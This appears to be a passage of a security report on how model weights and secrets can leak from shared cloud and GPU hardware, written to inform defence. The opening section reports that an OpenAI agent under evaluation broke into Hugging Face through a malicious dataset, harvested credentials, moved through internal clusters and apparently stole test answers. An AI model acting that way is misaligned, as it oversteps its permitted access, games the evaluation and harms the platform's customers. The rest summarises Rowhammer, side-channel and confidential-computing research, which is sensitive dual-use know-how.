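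### Intrusions at Hugging Face

Wiz's researchers reported their findings to the companies, but Hugging Face has also had intruders who did not. TechRadar's *Hugging Face reveals "unauthorized access" to AI model hosting platform* covered an earlier breach of Spaces, in which Hugging Face suspected that someone had accessed some of the secrets customers stored there. It revoked some access tokens and informed law enforcement. A thief can use a stolen token from anywhere until the company revokes it, so they do not have to share a machine with the victim.

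Forlini (2026) reported in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that OpenAI's models carried out the July 2026 breach while OpenAI was testing how well they could find and exploit software flaws. Hugging Face believes that the AI agent broke in to steal the solutions to the test.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, traced the entry to a malicious dataset. Flaws in how Hugging Face processes the datasets that users upload let the agent run code on one of the processing machines. The agent took control of that machine, collected cloud and cluster credentials, and moved into several internal clusters. The company found unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials. It found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or applications, but was still assessing whether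 the agent had reached customers' data.

The company later gave a more definite answer. According to the summary quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the agent accessed five customer datasets, whose names and files suggested a connection to the test. It also read operational records of search queries. Hugging Face says the agent accessed no other customer content and affected no other customer-facing models. The company does not mention private models separately, but its statement implies that the agent did not open other organisations' models. The finding comes from the company's own investigation, which drew on about 17,600 actions it could recover.

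The small loss also reflects what the agent was looking for. The recovered actions run from July 9 to July 13, a little under four and a half days. A thief with continuous access for that long could copy the 1 TB model at an average of about 21 megabits per second, slower than many home internet connections. Monitoring only for sudden, very large transfers might miss a transfer this slow, but an egress limit set well below that rate would slow the copying whether or not anyone noticed it.

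The agent entered Hugging Face through a data-processing service that many customers use, then relied on the platform's own credentials. Running a customer's model on a dedicated machine would therefore not have kept the agent out. Giving each customer a separate processing machine would have helped only if the credentials on that machine did not work elsewhere.

### Has anyone stolen frontier weights this way?

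None of these cases involved one tenant stealing a frontier model's weights from another. Wiz showed that customers' private models could be accessed on platforms that host models for many organisations. Frontier developers that rent whole machines for their largest models face a somewhat different risk, although they could still be attacked through shared storage, stolen keys and altered software.

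The lack of a known case is weak evidence that no such theft has happened. Copying weights leaves the original in place, so a developer may not notice the theft. A company that finds no trace of an intruder can be sure there was none only if its logs are complete. RAND's experts pointed out that thefts by states are the least likely to become known.

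## Can one tenant read another's GPU memory?

The attacks on AI platforms reached other customers' models through files, passwords and networks. When two tenants' programs run on the same GPU, one may also be able to read the other's data from the GPU's memory. In 2026, researchers ran two programs on a workstation card and used one to copy about 16 GB of the other's language-model weights in a minute and a half. Similar attacks have so far failed on both of the tested datacentre cards that use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the general type of memory in the H100 and its successors.

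### How a GPU keeps programs apart

*GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes how programs on an NVIDIA GPU access memory. Each program uses its own set of virtual addresses, and a unit on the GPU translates each one into a physical location by looking it up in that program's page table, which lists the blocks of memory, or pages, that the program may use. One tenant's table normally has no entry for another tenant's pages, so the tenant has no address it can use to request them.

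The driver writes these page tables. It runs on the host with kernel privileges, and programs have to ask it for memory. But it keeps the tables in the GPU's memory, sometimes close to ordinary data. Two bits in each entry indicate whether the page is in the GPU's memory or the host's. The GPU follows whatever an entry contains, so someone who could change a few bits of a page table could reach memory that the driver never granted them.

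Address translation separates programs' memory but does not erase it, so the driver or the hardware has to clear memory before it passes from one program to the next.

### Data left behind

*LeftoverLocals* (Sorensen and Khlaaf, 2024) showed that, without that clearing, one program can read data another has left in a GPU's local memory, a small working area for intermediate results. In the test, one program, the writer, repeatedly filled local memory with recognisable values. Another, the listener, read local memory without storing anything there first. The listener found the writer's values on many GPUs. This flaw is recorded as CVE-2023-4969.

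An attacker who had only the ordinary ability to run programs on a shared GPU could read a language model's responses to someone else. The flaw probably threatened conversations more than large sets of weights, because local memory is small and its contents change constantly. Earlier academic work had found similar leaks on NVIDIA GPUs, in several kinds of memory and across virtualised environments.

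Clearing memory removes this kind of leak, and NVIDIA's software now clears at least some of it. In the *GPUBreach* experiments, Lin and colleagues found that the software overwrote main memory on one card with zeros after a program released it. This is weak evidence about local memory or other makers' GPUs, so a tenant on a shared GPU would still have to ask what the provider clears and when.

Clearing memory also doesn't protect data while it is in use. Lin and colleagues, who had found a way to read all of the GPU's memory, used the clearing to find a victim's data. They filled the free memory with a known pattern, let the victim run, and looked for pages that had turned to zeros. About 100 pages had, which showed them where to look the next time. The victim was running an NVIDIA encryption library that kept its secret key in GPU memory for only about 0.6 milliseconds, but the attackers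 recovered the whole key in 44 of 1,000 attempts.

### From flipped bits to other programs' memory

The attackers had gained access to the whole memory through Rowhammer. Memory chips store each bit as an electric charge, in cells arranged in rows. Rowhammer opens one row repeatedly, which makes charge leak from nearby rows and may eventually flip a bit there. The chip regularly restores the charge in every row, so the attacker has to work quickly. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) had to open a row at least 12,300 times within about 22 milliseconds to flip a bit on an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 GB of memory.

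The card's memory also has a defence that looks for heavily used rows and restores their neighbours early. It appeared to track 16 rows in each bank (a section of a chip). Lin and colleagues overwhelmed it by opening more than 16 rows, most of them decoys.

*GPUHammer* was the first Rowhammer attack on a discrete GPU. It produced only eight bit flips across four memory banks, but flipping the right bit of one weight cut an image-recognition model's accuracy from 80 percent to less than 0.1 percent. A malicious tenant taking turns on the GPU could ruin a neighbour's model this way, but would learn nothing about its weights.

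In 2026, three research teams attacked page tables instead. The attacker flips a bit in one of its own page tables, which changes the physical location that an entry points to. If the entry now points to another of the attacker's page tables, the attacker can edit that table like ordinary data and give itself access to any page on the GPU. The victim's data does not have to be near the flipped bit.

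GPUBreach is one of these attacks. The other two, GDDRHammer and GeForge, differ mainly in which table they corrupt. According to a joint statement in The Hacker News (2026), GDDRHammer alters the last-level page table, and GeForge alters the last-level directory, which points to such tables. Both gain access to GPU and host memory. GeForge also worked on a consumer card, the RTX 3060, with 1,171 bit flips, according to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026).

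*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) then produced far more flips. Earlier attacks wasted much of the available time by opening decoy rows about as often as the rows next to the target. GPUThor concentrates on the rows next to the target. It also uses the finding that the memory's defence acts only about once in every 72 refresh intervals, rather than in every one, as earlier work had assumed. The table uses the flip counts that Lin and colleagues collected from the five papers. The IOMMU guards the host's memory against the GPU, and ECC is the GPU's error correction.

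| Attack | Flips per GB on the A6000 | Control of the host | Worked with ECC on |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 | Not attempted | No |
| GeForge | 18 | With the IOMMU off | No |
| GPUBreach | 45 | Even with the IOMMU on | No |
| GDDRHammer | 758 | With the IOMMU off | No |
| GPUThor | 114,488 | Even with the IOMMU on | Yes |

More flips also make the attack faster. With ECC off, a page-table attack on the A6000 took almost 22 hours using GPUHammer's method and about a minute using GPUThor's. Most of the difference was in the time needed to find a suitable bit.

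### Why the IOMMU was not enough

An attacker who controls a page table can change the two bits that specify which memory a page is in, and so direct the GPU to the host's memory. This exposes all of the host's memory unless an IOMMU restricts the GPU to the areas that the driver has set aside for communicating with the GPU.

GPUBreach exploited those areas. The driver reads messages there that normally come from trusted parts of the GPU, and it used a length given in one of them without checking it. Lin and colleagues altered that length to make the driver write past the end of its own storage, then used this to gain root on the host. The IOMMU worked as intended, and the flaw was in the driver. Stricter checks in the driver would block this route to the host, but the attacker could still read the GPU's memory, which the IOMMU does not control.

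The risk to other tenants from a compromised GPU driver depends on where the driver runs. If several tenants' containers share one host and its driver, taking over the driver is as bad as a container escape. If the provider assigns a whole GPU to each virtual machine, the driver runs inside the tenant's own machine. The tenant normally has root there already, so taking over the driver doesn't by itself help them attack other tenants.

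### What error correction still achieves

NVIDIA recommends ECC as the main defence against Rowhammer on GPUs. Lin and colleagues inferred from the errors they caused that the A6000 stores one extra byte for every 16 bytes of data, which is enough to correct one flipped bit and detect two. In the *GPUHammer* tests, turning ECC on slowed machine-learning programs by 3 to 10 percent and took up about 6 percent of the memory. ECC was enough to stop the four earlier attacks because they caused so few flips that two were unlikely to fall in the same 16 bytes.

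GPUThor causes enough bit flips for two or even three to occur in the same block of data that the GPU checks for errors. When the GPU detects two, it shuts down the programs running on it, but only after about 10 milliseconds. In that time, the attacker's program can still use the corrupted page table. When there are three, the GPU may treat them as a single flip, "correct" the wrong bit and keep running.

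In four banks of an A6000 with ECC on, Lin and colleagues caused 94 detected errors and one undetected error. The undetected error and 26 of the detected ones were suitable for an attack. The detected errors gave them root on the host only with the IOMMU off, but the undetected error worked even with it on.

ECC still made the attack much harder. Preparing it took about four days, compared with about a minute on the same card without ECC. The researchers also had the card to themselves, which made it easier to predict where the driver would place their page tables. A tenant who often moves between cards, or whose neighbours keep requesting and releasing memory, would probably find the attack harder. The GPU counts the errors it corrects, so an operator may also notice the preparation, although the counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors.

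Some providers leave this protection off. *GPUBreach* reports that two cloud services offered A6000 and A4000 cards with ECC disabled by default. For *GPUThor*, the researchers rented three other cards from a provider that gave them no way to turn ECC on.

### How much of a model the attackers copied

*GPUBreach* tested weight theft on models from four families with 7 or 8 billion parameters. While the victim ran a model continuously on the same GPU, the attackers copied about 16 GB in roughly a minute and a half. They then spent about 15 minutes comparing simple statistics for each layer, such as the average weight, with those of published models. This reliably identified the family, even when the model had been trained further.

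The researchers did not turn the copy into a working model, leaving that to future research. Still, they recovered the encryption key, so their access was good enough to recover exact data. Weights are an easier target in one respect, because they stay in memory as long as the model is in service.

At the same speed, an attacker would need about 12 minutes to read one GPU's 125 GB share of the 1 TB model. But holding that model would take at least 21 A6000s, and a developer would be far more likely to run it on eight H200s, which use HBM.

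### Does it work on datacentre memory?

All the reported successes were on cards with GDDR6, a type of graphics memory. GPUThor worked on NVIDIA's Ampere-generation A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000. The researchers found no bit flips on two cards with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the A100 tested with GPUHammer and the A30 tested with GPUThor. GPUThor also failed on several cards with graphics memory, including the A10, L4, L40 and RTX 4090, so memory type alone doesn't determine whether the attack works.

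These failures are weaker evidence than the successes. *GPUThor* tested only 1 GB of memory on each of the additional cards, using patterns developed for cards already known to be vulnerable. Such results can change quickly. On the A6000, the reported flips rose from 16 to more than 114,000 per GB in a little over a year, with no change to the card. HBM is also vulnerable in principle. *GPUHammer* reports that other researchers have flipped bits in HBM2 chips with specialised test equipment, after opening a row about 20,000 times.

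The memory in newer accelerators can correct single bit flips inside the chip, which makes an attack harder but also hides flips from anyone testing for them. These researchers did not test the H100, H200 or B200. *GPUBreach* notes that NVIDIA's security notice suggests the Hopper and Blackwell generations, which include those GPUs, may be affected. For now, a developer can treat an attack on these GPUs as unproven, but has little basis for ruling one out.

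### Do different customers share the vulnerable cards?

To steal a neighbour's weights, an attacker also needs a provider that puts different customers on one vulnerable card. *GPUHammer* gives the example of Google Kubernetes Engine, a service for running containers, where time-sharing lets several users take turns on a GPU. Those users may all belong to one organisation, so the example shows that users can share a card, but not that Google puts different customers on the same one. Customers are more likely to share a card on a smaller platform that runs many customers' containers on its own machines.

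Other ways of sharing offer more protection. GPUBreach needs a feature that lets the GPU and the host share one set of addresses, and Lin and colleagues say this feature is unavailable when several virtual machines take turns on one GPU. MIG's separate memory channels prevent a tenant from flipping bits in a neighbour's data, but the researchers list MIG's effect on their page-table attack as unknown. GPUThor caused no flips on the L4, the card that AWS rents out in fractions. But the GPUBreach team used simulated flips to confirm that an attacker who could cause real ones on an L4 could take over its host.

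Cross-tenant Rowhammer mainly threatens small models on cheaper cards, because the largest models fill whole machines. A frontier developer has more reason to worry about its own less trusted programs, since a program with few privileges could use the same attack to take over a single-tenant machine. RAND's rule against running less-secure applications on devices that hold weights also covers this case.

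### Hiding the layout of the weights

Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026), in *CloakLM*, propose a software defence that lets an attacker copy the memory but tries to make the copy useless. Programs for serving models usually place the weights in large, continuous stretches of memory, in a predictable order. Someone with a raw copy can use that order to work out where each layer begins and ends. CloakLM disrupts it in three ways:

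- It loads the layers in a random order.
- It scatters the 2 MB pages that contain the weights across the GPU's physical memory, and can shuffle them again while the model is running.
- It fills the connection between the host and the GPU with meaningless traffic, which slows down anyone copying data over it.

The model still runs normally, because its virtual addresses lead to the right pages wherever they are.

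Jain and colleagues tested it on L40S GPUs with three models of 8 to 30 billion parameters. They measured no slowdown in ordinary use. Each shuffle took between 1.5 and 3 seconds. Frequent shuffling reduced performance, but shuffling once every 1,000 model steps had a negligible effect. The extra traffic lengthened loading by about 9 seconds for the smallest model and 35 seconds for the largest. It also increased the time to copy 48 GB from about 45 seconds to more than eight minutes.

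The researchers then tried to rebuild models from copied memory by testing different orders of the pieces until the model gave a known correct answer. In about eight hours, they could reassemble up to 11 GB without CloakLM, but not even 64 MB with it. A better method might recover more, because CloakLM moves the weights without changing or encrypting them. If the victim had adapted a published model, for instance, a thief might match each page to the original by its contents.

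A second test imitated a device that eavesdrops on the connection to the GPU. CloakLM reduced the accuracy of the reconstructed model from about 90 percent to about 50 percent, no better than guessing between two answers. But the model under attack was a small image classifier, and the researchers simulated the eavesdropping in software.

CloakLM assumes an attacker outside the software that serves the model, such as someone with physical access to the machine or control of another GPU on the same fabric. It trusts the host's operating system, hypervisor and drivers. Jain and colleagues also exclude attackers who gain extra privileges or can read the page tables. CloakLM therefore offers little protection against GPUBreach or GPUThor, because both give the attacker access to the page tables, which record where every page of the weights is stored.

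## How much can a neighbour learn without breaking in?

A tenant can learn about its neighbours without escaping from its virtual machine or altering a page table. Programs on the same machine share caches, memory controllers and other parts, so a tenant can time its own work to find out how a neighbour is using them. In 2025, researchers reported using such a side channel to copy a web server's private key from another virtual machine on Google Cloud, at about one byte per second. At that speed, copying the 1 TB model would take more than 31,000 years.

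### Two ways to learn from shared hardware

Contention arises when two programs need the same part and one slows the other down. The best-studied case involves the processor's cache, a small, fast memory for recently used data. The cache consists of many small groups of slots, called sets, and data from any given address can go into only one of them. In an attack called Prime+Probe, the attacker takes three steps:

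1. It fills one set with its own data.
2. It waits while the victim runs.
3. It reads its own data again and times each read. A slow read means that the victim used the set and pushed some of the attacker's data out.

The attacker learns when the victim used the cache set but doesn't see the victim's data. This reveals a secret only if the secret affects which memory addresses the victim uses. Some encryption programs, for example, run different instructions for a 0 and a 1 in a key. A language model normally does the same arithmetic in the same order whatever the values of its weights, so cache contention can reveal how much work the model is doing but very little about the weights.

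Speculative execution can expose the contents of memory. A processor often predicts what a program will do next and starts that work early. For example, a program may check that a requested position is within a list before reading it. The processor may predict that the check will pass and read the position before the check finishes. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the result, but the data it fetched stays in the cache. An attacker who can influence the prediction can make the processor read a secret and then fetch a second address that depends on the secret's value. By timing memory accesses, the attacker can tell which address was cached and work out the secret from it.

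### Getting onto the victim's machine

The attacker's program has to run on the same physical machine as the victim's. In 2009, Ristenpart and colleagues studied how AWS assigned virtual machines to hosts and developed ways to place one on the same host as a victim's. In 2015, İnci and colleagues used Prime+Probe to extract RSA encryption keys on AWS. In *Last-Level Cache Side-Channel Attacks Are Feasible in the Modern Public Cloud* (2024), Zhao, Fletcher and colleagues explain why that method no longer works. It needed a long time on the host, large blocks of memory that some container services do not offer, and a cache design that Intel has since dropped from its server processors.

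If a developer has a host to itself, the provider will not place another customer's program there. Side channels between tenants therefore matter most to organisations that rent part of a machine. They can also affect a developer's supporting services, such as a web server that receives requests for a model, if those run on shared hosts.

### A signing key on Google Cloud Run

Zhao and colleagues attacked Google Cloud Run, which runs customers' programs on demand in containers. The same group had already shown how to get a container placed on the same host as a chosen victim there. The attack was difficult because programs on such services often stay on a host for only minutes, and other tenants' activity fills the cache with noise. Providers generally don't let different tenants use a processor core at the same time, so the attackers monitored cache hardware that all the cores share.

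To monitor a cache set, an attacker must first find enough of its own addresses that map to that set. The most common machine type on Cloud Run has 57,344 sets. Preparing for all of them with earlier methods would have taken at least 14.6 hours, much longer than a typical container stays on one host. Zhao and colleagues did it in 2.4 minutes on average.

The attackers targeted a program that signed messages using an old version of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Each signature used a new 571-bit secret number, and someone who learns parts of several such numbers can work out the private signing key. The library processed the number one bit at a time. When the bit had one of the two values, the library fetched a particular piece of code again halfway through the step. The attackers looked for a cache set with accesses at this regular rhythm, which distinguished it from other tenants'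 activity, and then read off the bits.

The researchers found a signal in 47 of 52 attempts. They recovered a median of 81 percent of each number's bits, and about 3 percent of the recovered bits were wrong. Once the attacker was on the right host, the attack took an average of 19 seconds.

The library spent less than three milliseconds on each secret number, so the attackers recovered more than 160,000 bits per second during that time. They could not have copied other data this fast, because the speed depended on a program that processed a secret bit by bit and behaved differently for each bit's value.

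Conditions also favoured the attackers, who knew the layout of the library, owned both containers, and could trigger signing by sending requests to the victim. The OpenSSL version was obsolete, and a library that accesses the same addresses whatever the key would have given them nothing to observe. Updating the software is a much cheaper remedy for this particular leak than renting a whole host.

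Zhao and colleagues note that AWS dismissed Prime+Probe attacks on the last-level cache as impractical in its security documentation. They tested only Google's service but believe that AWS and Microsoft Azure may also be vulnerable, because their techniques apply to any recent Intel server with the same cache design.

### Reading another virtual machine's memory

Horn (2018), of Google's Project Zero, used speculative execution to read the memory of an operating system's kernel from an ordinary program, at about 2,000 bytes per second. Processor makers and cloud providers responded with many separate defences. *Rain*, by Hertogh, Quakkelaar and colleagues, showed that an attacker could still expose data by combining two flaws known since 2018, in an attack called L1TF Reloaded.

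L1TF is a flaw in older Intel processors. A virtual machine controls its own page tables and can mark an entry as invalid. The processor then stops translating that address, but still checks its innermost cache, L1, for data from the physical location in the entry. If the data is there, the processor briefly uses it. An attacker can therefore learn the contents of any location on the host whose data is in the L1 cache at that moment.

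Providers dealt with L1TF by clearing the L1 cache at certain points before a virtual machine runs, and by keeping different tenants' virtual machines off the same core. However, the hypervisor still has to run on a tenant's core to handle that tenant's requests. Hertogh and colleagues found a place where the hypervisor checks a number from the virtual machine before using it to look up an entry in a list. When they supplied a number that was too large, the processor speculatively fetched data from far outside the list and left it in the L1 cache. A second program they ran on the same core then used L1TF to read the data.

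The researchers rented whole hosts from Google and AWS to avoid putting other customers at risk, and ran both the attacking and victim virtual machines themselves. Both companies confirmed that their shared hosts use the same hardware and software. On Google's machines, the attack recovered a web server's complete private key in 25 of 28 runs, and the successful runs took 14.2 hours on average. The attackers spent about three-quarters of that time finding the hypervisor's list in memory, and less than half an hour copying the key. When they added programs that heavily loaded the cache, disk and network, the attack still succeeded in all ten runs but took about an hour longer. Neither company's monitoring detected the work, which lasted several months.

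Anyone with the stolen key can impersonate the web server. If that server receives requests for a model, an attacker who can also redirect customers' connections could collect their prompts.

At AWS, the researchers obtained only non-sensitive data belonging to the host. AWS removes customers' memory from the addresses that its hypervisor can use, so the processor has no customer data to fetch by mistake. Saidi says in *Amazon EC2 defenses against L1TF Reloaded* that customers' data on AWS's current virtual machine system was not at risk. AWS says it designs its systems to withstand classes of attack that nobody has yet made practical, and this case supports the claim.

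Both companies patched the flaw in the hypervisor. Google also introduced a system that prevents the hypervisor from accessing sensitive data during most of the hypervisor's work. SecurityWeek reported that Google paid the researchers $151,515, the highest award in its cloud programme. Newer Intel processors do not have the L1TF flaw, and machines built for H100s or later GPUs would normally use them. The older machines that a developer rents for supporting services are more likely to be vulnerable.

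Newer processors have had other leaks, including VMScape, which researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed in September 2025. A processor bases its guesses partly on a record of what programs did at earlier decision points. According to the researchers' summary, quoted in *CVE-2025-40300 / VMScape* (Solar Designer, 2025), all of AMD's Zen processors up to Zen 5 fail to separate the host's records from those of its virtual machines. A virtual machine can therefore cause wrong guesses in a program on the host. The researchers used this to extract secrets from QEMU, a program that many Linux hosts use to provide virtual machines with simulated devices.

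The VMScape attack read the memory of a host program rather than that of a neighbouring virtual machine, so the risk to other tenants depends on what secrets the program holds. SC Media reports that it read 32 bytes per second, with 98.7 percent of bytes correct and a success rate of 43 percent. Kaspersky, a security company, reports the same speed on AMD's Zen 4. At that speed, the attack could expose a disk encryption key within 128 seconds.

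Linux developers fixed the problem by having Linux clear the processor's record between running a potentially malicious virtual machine and running a program such as QEMU. Some Intel processors also needed a fix, and Intel's *More Information on VMSCAPE* states that existing protections are sufficient once Linux applies them to these programs. Xen, a different hypervisor, was not affected.

Another leak on Zen 4 exposed data directly from one virtual machine to another. *Enter, Exit, Page Fault, Leak* (2025) describes how an attacker could use it to read any chosen part of a victim's memory, one bit at a time. AMD has since published protections. The leak was one of four previously unknown ones that the researchers found by testing the boundaries between programs, so there may well be others. A tenant with a whole host to itself is also protected from neighbours who exploit any such leaks.

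### What a GPU neighbour can observe

Researchers often measure a leak by building a covert channel, a hidden path through which two cooperating programs exchange data. The sending program is written to make the signal as clear as possible. A model server is not written to do this, so the speed of a covert channel does not show how fast the server would leak secrets.

Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026), in *PAGE404*, tested both kinds of channel on NVIDIA's GH200, which links a CPU and a GPU so that the GPU can read the CPU's memory directly. The chip counts how often the GPU reads each region of that memory. By default, once the count reaches 256, the driver moves the page into the GPU's memory. The researchers divided the GPU into MIG partitions and found that they all shared one limited pool of counters. A program that used up the pool could stop another partition's pages from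 moving on schedule. The partitions also shared the driver, so activity in one partition delayed page moves in another.

Two cooperating programs in separate partitions could exchange 8,500 bits per second with 1.5 percent errors, or 15,500 with about 5 percent. The researchers obtained only general information from programs that were not cooperating. They used the counters to identify which of ten GPU programs a neighbour was running with 94 percent accuracy, provided that the program used ordinary host memory. They used the driver's delays to tell language models apart with roughly 90 percent accuracy and to estimate the length of a prompt with an average error of 4.6 tokens.

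An attacker identifies a model this way by comparing its activity with recordings of models they already know. The comparison could show that another tenant was running a particular published model, but it would not by itself reveal the design of a secret one.

NVIDIA acknowledged the findings but did not consider them a security issue. It argued that the leaked information is coarse and that tenants who do not trust each other do not share NVLink. Nazaraliyev and colleagues reply that the attack does not need a shared NVLink connection. In their tests, the tenants ran in containers on one driver, whereas NVIDIA recommends a separate virtual machine for each tenant. But the researchers say NVIDIA's technology for sharing a GPU between virtual machines does not support chips with Arm processors, such as the GH200. An operator who wants strong separation on these chips may have to give each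 tenant a whole chip.

Tenants who each have their own GPU can still affect one another through the host's memory. Song, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, put an attacker and a victim on separate GPUs in one machine. When the victim's GPU writes to many different pages of host memory, the IOMMU has to look up many addresses in tables also stored there. These lookups delay the attacker's reads. The signal disappeared when the researchers turned the IOMMU off, but the IOMMU also keeps each GPU out of other tenants' memory, so turning it off is not a practical defence.

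Used as a covert channel, the delays carried one 512-bit message without errors at 20 bits per second. At 100 bits per second, about 9 percent of the bits were wrong.

Song and colleagues also estimated the length of a language model's answers. Their estimates correlated with the true lengths at 0.99 when they fixed the lengths in advance, and at 0.71 to 0.80 when the model stopped on its own. They could sometimes detect that a model had refused a request, because a refusal is often shorter than an answer. For the smallest model, their accuracy was 95.5 percent, averaged over refusals and answers, where guessing would give 50 percent. The method failed for Mistral-7B, which gave full-length answers to requests that break typical usage policies.

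The length attack worked from start to finish on only six of nine new runs of the larger models. It also required unusual conditions:

- The victim had to keep part of its model in host memory, as an operator might do when the model does not fit on the GPU.
- The host's memory had to be busy, although the attacker could create this load.
- Requests had to arrive one at a time, at least a couple of seconds apart.

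The researchers detected nothing from a setup based on vLLM and LMCache, two programs for serving models in production. A busy commercial service handles many requests at once, so it is a poor target for this attack.

The signal also depended on the tenants sharing a memory controller. In a server with two processors, a victim on the same controller lengthened the attacker's reads by 336 nanoseconds, compared with 0.3 nanoseconds for a victim on the other controller. A provider could therefore almost eliminate this leak by keeping tenants on different processors, without giving each tenant a whole host.

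### Leak rates against the size of the weights

The table shows how long an attacker would need to copy different kinds of data at three published speeds and one assumed speed. These times are for an attacker who has already found the data and can read it continuously without errors. The 16 GB model is the same size as the one Lin and colleagues copied in their GPUBreach attack.

| Speed | 256-bit key | 10 KB prompt | 16 GB model | 1 TB model |
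|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1TF Reloaded, about 8 bits per second | 32 seconds | 2.8 hours | 507 years | 31,700 years |
| VMScape, 256 bits per second | 1 second | 5 minutes | 16 years | 990 years |
| Assumed, 1,000 bits per second | 0.26 seconds | 80 seconds | 4 years | 254 years |
| Horn, about 16,000 bits per second | 0.02 seconds | 5 seconds | 93 days | 16 years |

At 1,000 bits per second, copying even a 100 GB model would take about 25 years. Copying the 1 TB model in a month would take about 3.1 million bits per second, nearly 200 times the speed of Horn's attack. The fastest covert channel in *PAGE404* was slightly slower than Horn's attack, so copying the weights would take slightly longer even if they leaked at the channel's full speed.

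Errors make bulk copying harder still. If 98.7 percent of bytes were correct, as in VMScape, a copy of the 1 TB model would contain about 13 billion wrong bytes. The GPUHammer attack ruined an image-recognition model by changing a single bit. An attacker could read each byte several times to reduce errors, but the copying would take several times as long. Errors in a key are much easier to deal with. Hertogh and colleagues checked their copy of an RSA key by testing whether the numbers they had copied were prime, as the parts of such a key must be.

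The attacks on CPUs are also limited because they read the host's memory, whereas a large model normally stays in GPU memory while it is in use. Its weights may pass through host memory during loading, which takes about 27 seconds for the 1 TB model on the AWS machine with B300s. In that time, L1TF Reloaded could copy about 27 bytes and an attack at Horn's speed about 54 KB. The attacker would have longer if the operator kept a copy in host memory to speed up restarts.

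A popular model runs on many machines, so an attacker beside 100 copies could save time by reading a different part from each. Reading the 1 TB model this way would take about 58 days at Horn's speed and about ten years at VMScape's. But the attacker would need a place on a host for each copy, and a model of this size usually fills its hosts.

Small models are a more realistic target. Copying a 16 GB model in a month requires about 49,000 bits per second, only three times Horn's speed. Some organisations customise a published model by training a small set of extra weights, which can contain their valuable work but might take up only 100 MB. If those weights were in host memory, an attacker could copy them in about nine days at 1,000 bits per second, or in five weeks at VMScape's speed.

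Faster methods of copying GPU memory need more access than a neighbour normally has. Jain and colleagues describe TunnelS, an attack that copies GPU memory at high speed through a modified driver, and Hermes, which reconstructs a model by recording traffic on the physical connection between host and GPU. A tenant would have to break through the software barriers or get into the building to use either.

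Keys remain the most serious concern, because an attacker who slowly extracted a key to the storage service could then download the 1 TB model within hours. The machines that hold such keys may have no GPUs, and a developer that reserves whole hosts for its models may still run these machines on shared hosts. An attack like L1TF Reloaded would usually be too slow to find a key that expires after an hour, but not one that stays valid for months.

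## Does confidential computing make shared hardware safe enough?

In an ordinary cloud, anyone who controls a host's hypervisor can read the memory of every virtual machine on it. Confidential computing prevents this by encrypting a tenant's memory with keys that the hypervisor never holds. It is meant to keep out other tenants who have broken into the host and the provider's own administrators. On well-configured machines, it slows language models by only a few percent. But researchers have repeatedly broken the CPU protections it depends on, in one case with $159 of parts.

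### How the weights reach a protected GPU

*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) explains that confidential computing on NVIDIA GPUs works only with a CPU that can run confidential virtual machines. Such a CPU encrypts each machine's memory with a temporary key and prevents the hypervisor from reading or altering that memory. Intel's technology for this is TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP. The provider typically gives the confidential virtual machine a whole GPU by passthrough.

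The steps below follow NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories*, with details of the GPU from Gu and colleagues:

1. The developer encrypts the weight files and keeps the key in a separate key service.
2. The provider starts a confidential virtual machine. The CPU records a fingerprint of the software it loads, which would change if anyone altered that software.
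3. The GPU's driver, running inside the virtual machine, agrees on secret keys with a processor on the GPU. These keys encrypt the data that passes between them.
4. A program in the virtual machine asks the key service for the weight key and sends attestation, meaning signed reports from the CPU and the GPU. The CPU's report includes the fingerprint. The GPU's signature traces back to a unique key that NVIDIA burned into the chip during manufacturing.
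5. A checking service compares both reports with a list of approved hardware and software. It may ask NVIDIA or Intel to check the reports from their own chips.
6. If the reports pass, the key service sends the weight key into the virtual machine. Software there decrypts the weights in protected memory, then encrypts them again for the trip to the GPU, which decrypts them on arrival.

Attestation also makes encrypting the stored weights more effective. An attacker who got into a shared file store, as Wiz's researchers did at SAP, would still need the key, and the key service should not release it to the attacker's machine.

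The extra encryption need not delay loading much. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) moved data into a protected B200 at about 10 GB per second. If eight GPUs each loaded at that speed at once, the 1 TB model would take 12.5 seconds to load, less than the 27 seconds an AWS machine with B300s needs to fetch it from storage.

### What the hardware encrypts and what it only blocks

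Encryption protects data even from someone who taps the wires. Access control only blocks requests that arrive by the normal routes, so that person could still read the data.

NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs, which include the H100 and H200, store the weights unencrypted in GPU memory. Hardware firewalls stop the CPU and other GPUs from reaching the protected part of that memory. Accounts conflict on whether the next generation, Blackwell, encrypts GPU memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the B100 does, but no cloud provider offered a B100 in confidential mode at the time. Asad and Grunseid make a similar claim in their introduction, but their detailed list of what the hardware encrypts omits GPU memory.

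| Where the weights are | Hopper (H100, H200) | Blackwell (B200, B300) |
|---|---|---|
| Host memory | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| Link between CPU and GPU | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| GPU memory | Access control only | Access control; accounts of encryption conflict |
| Links between GPUs in one machine | Unencrypted in the eight-GPU mode | Encrypted for up to eight GPUs |

The uncertainty about Blackwell matters mainly for defence against very capable attackers. High-bandwidth memory is in the same package as the GPU's processor, so an attacker would have to open the package to tap it. Gu and colleagues consider this difficult and likely to destroy the chip. NVIDIA does not claim to protect against this kind of attack.

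Large models also depend on the links between GPUs. For H100 and H200 machines, NVIDIA offers a mode that puts all eight GPUs and the four switches between them in one confidential virtual machine. This mode leaves traffic between the GPUs unencrypted for speed, but attestation covers the switches as well as the GPUs. No other tenant has a GPU on these links, though someone with access to the circuit board might be able to tap them. NVIDIA encrypts traffic between GPUs on B200 and B300 machines, and its newer Rubin generation extends the protected area to a whole rack of 72 GPUs.

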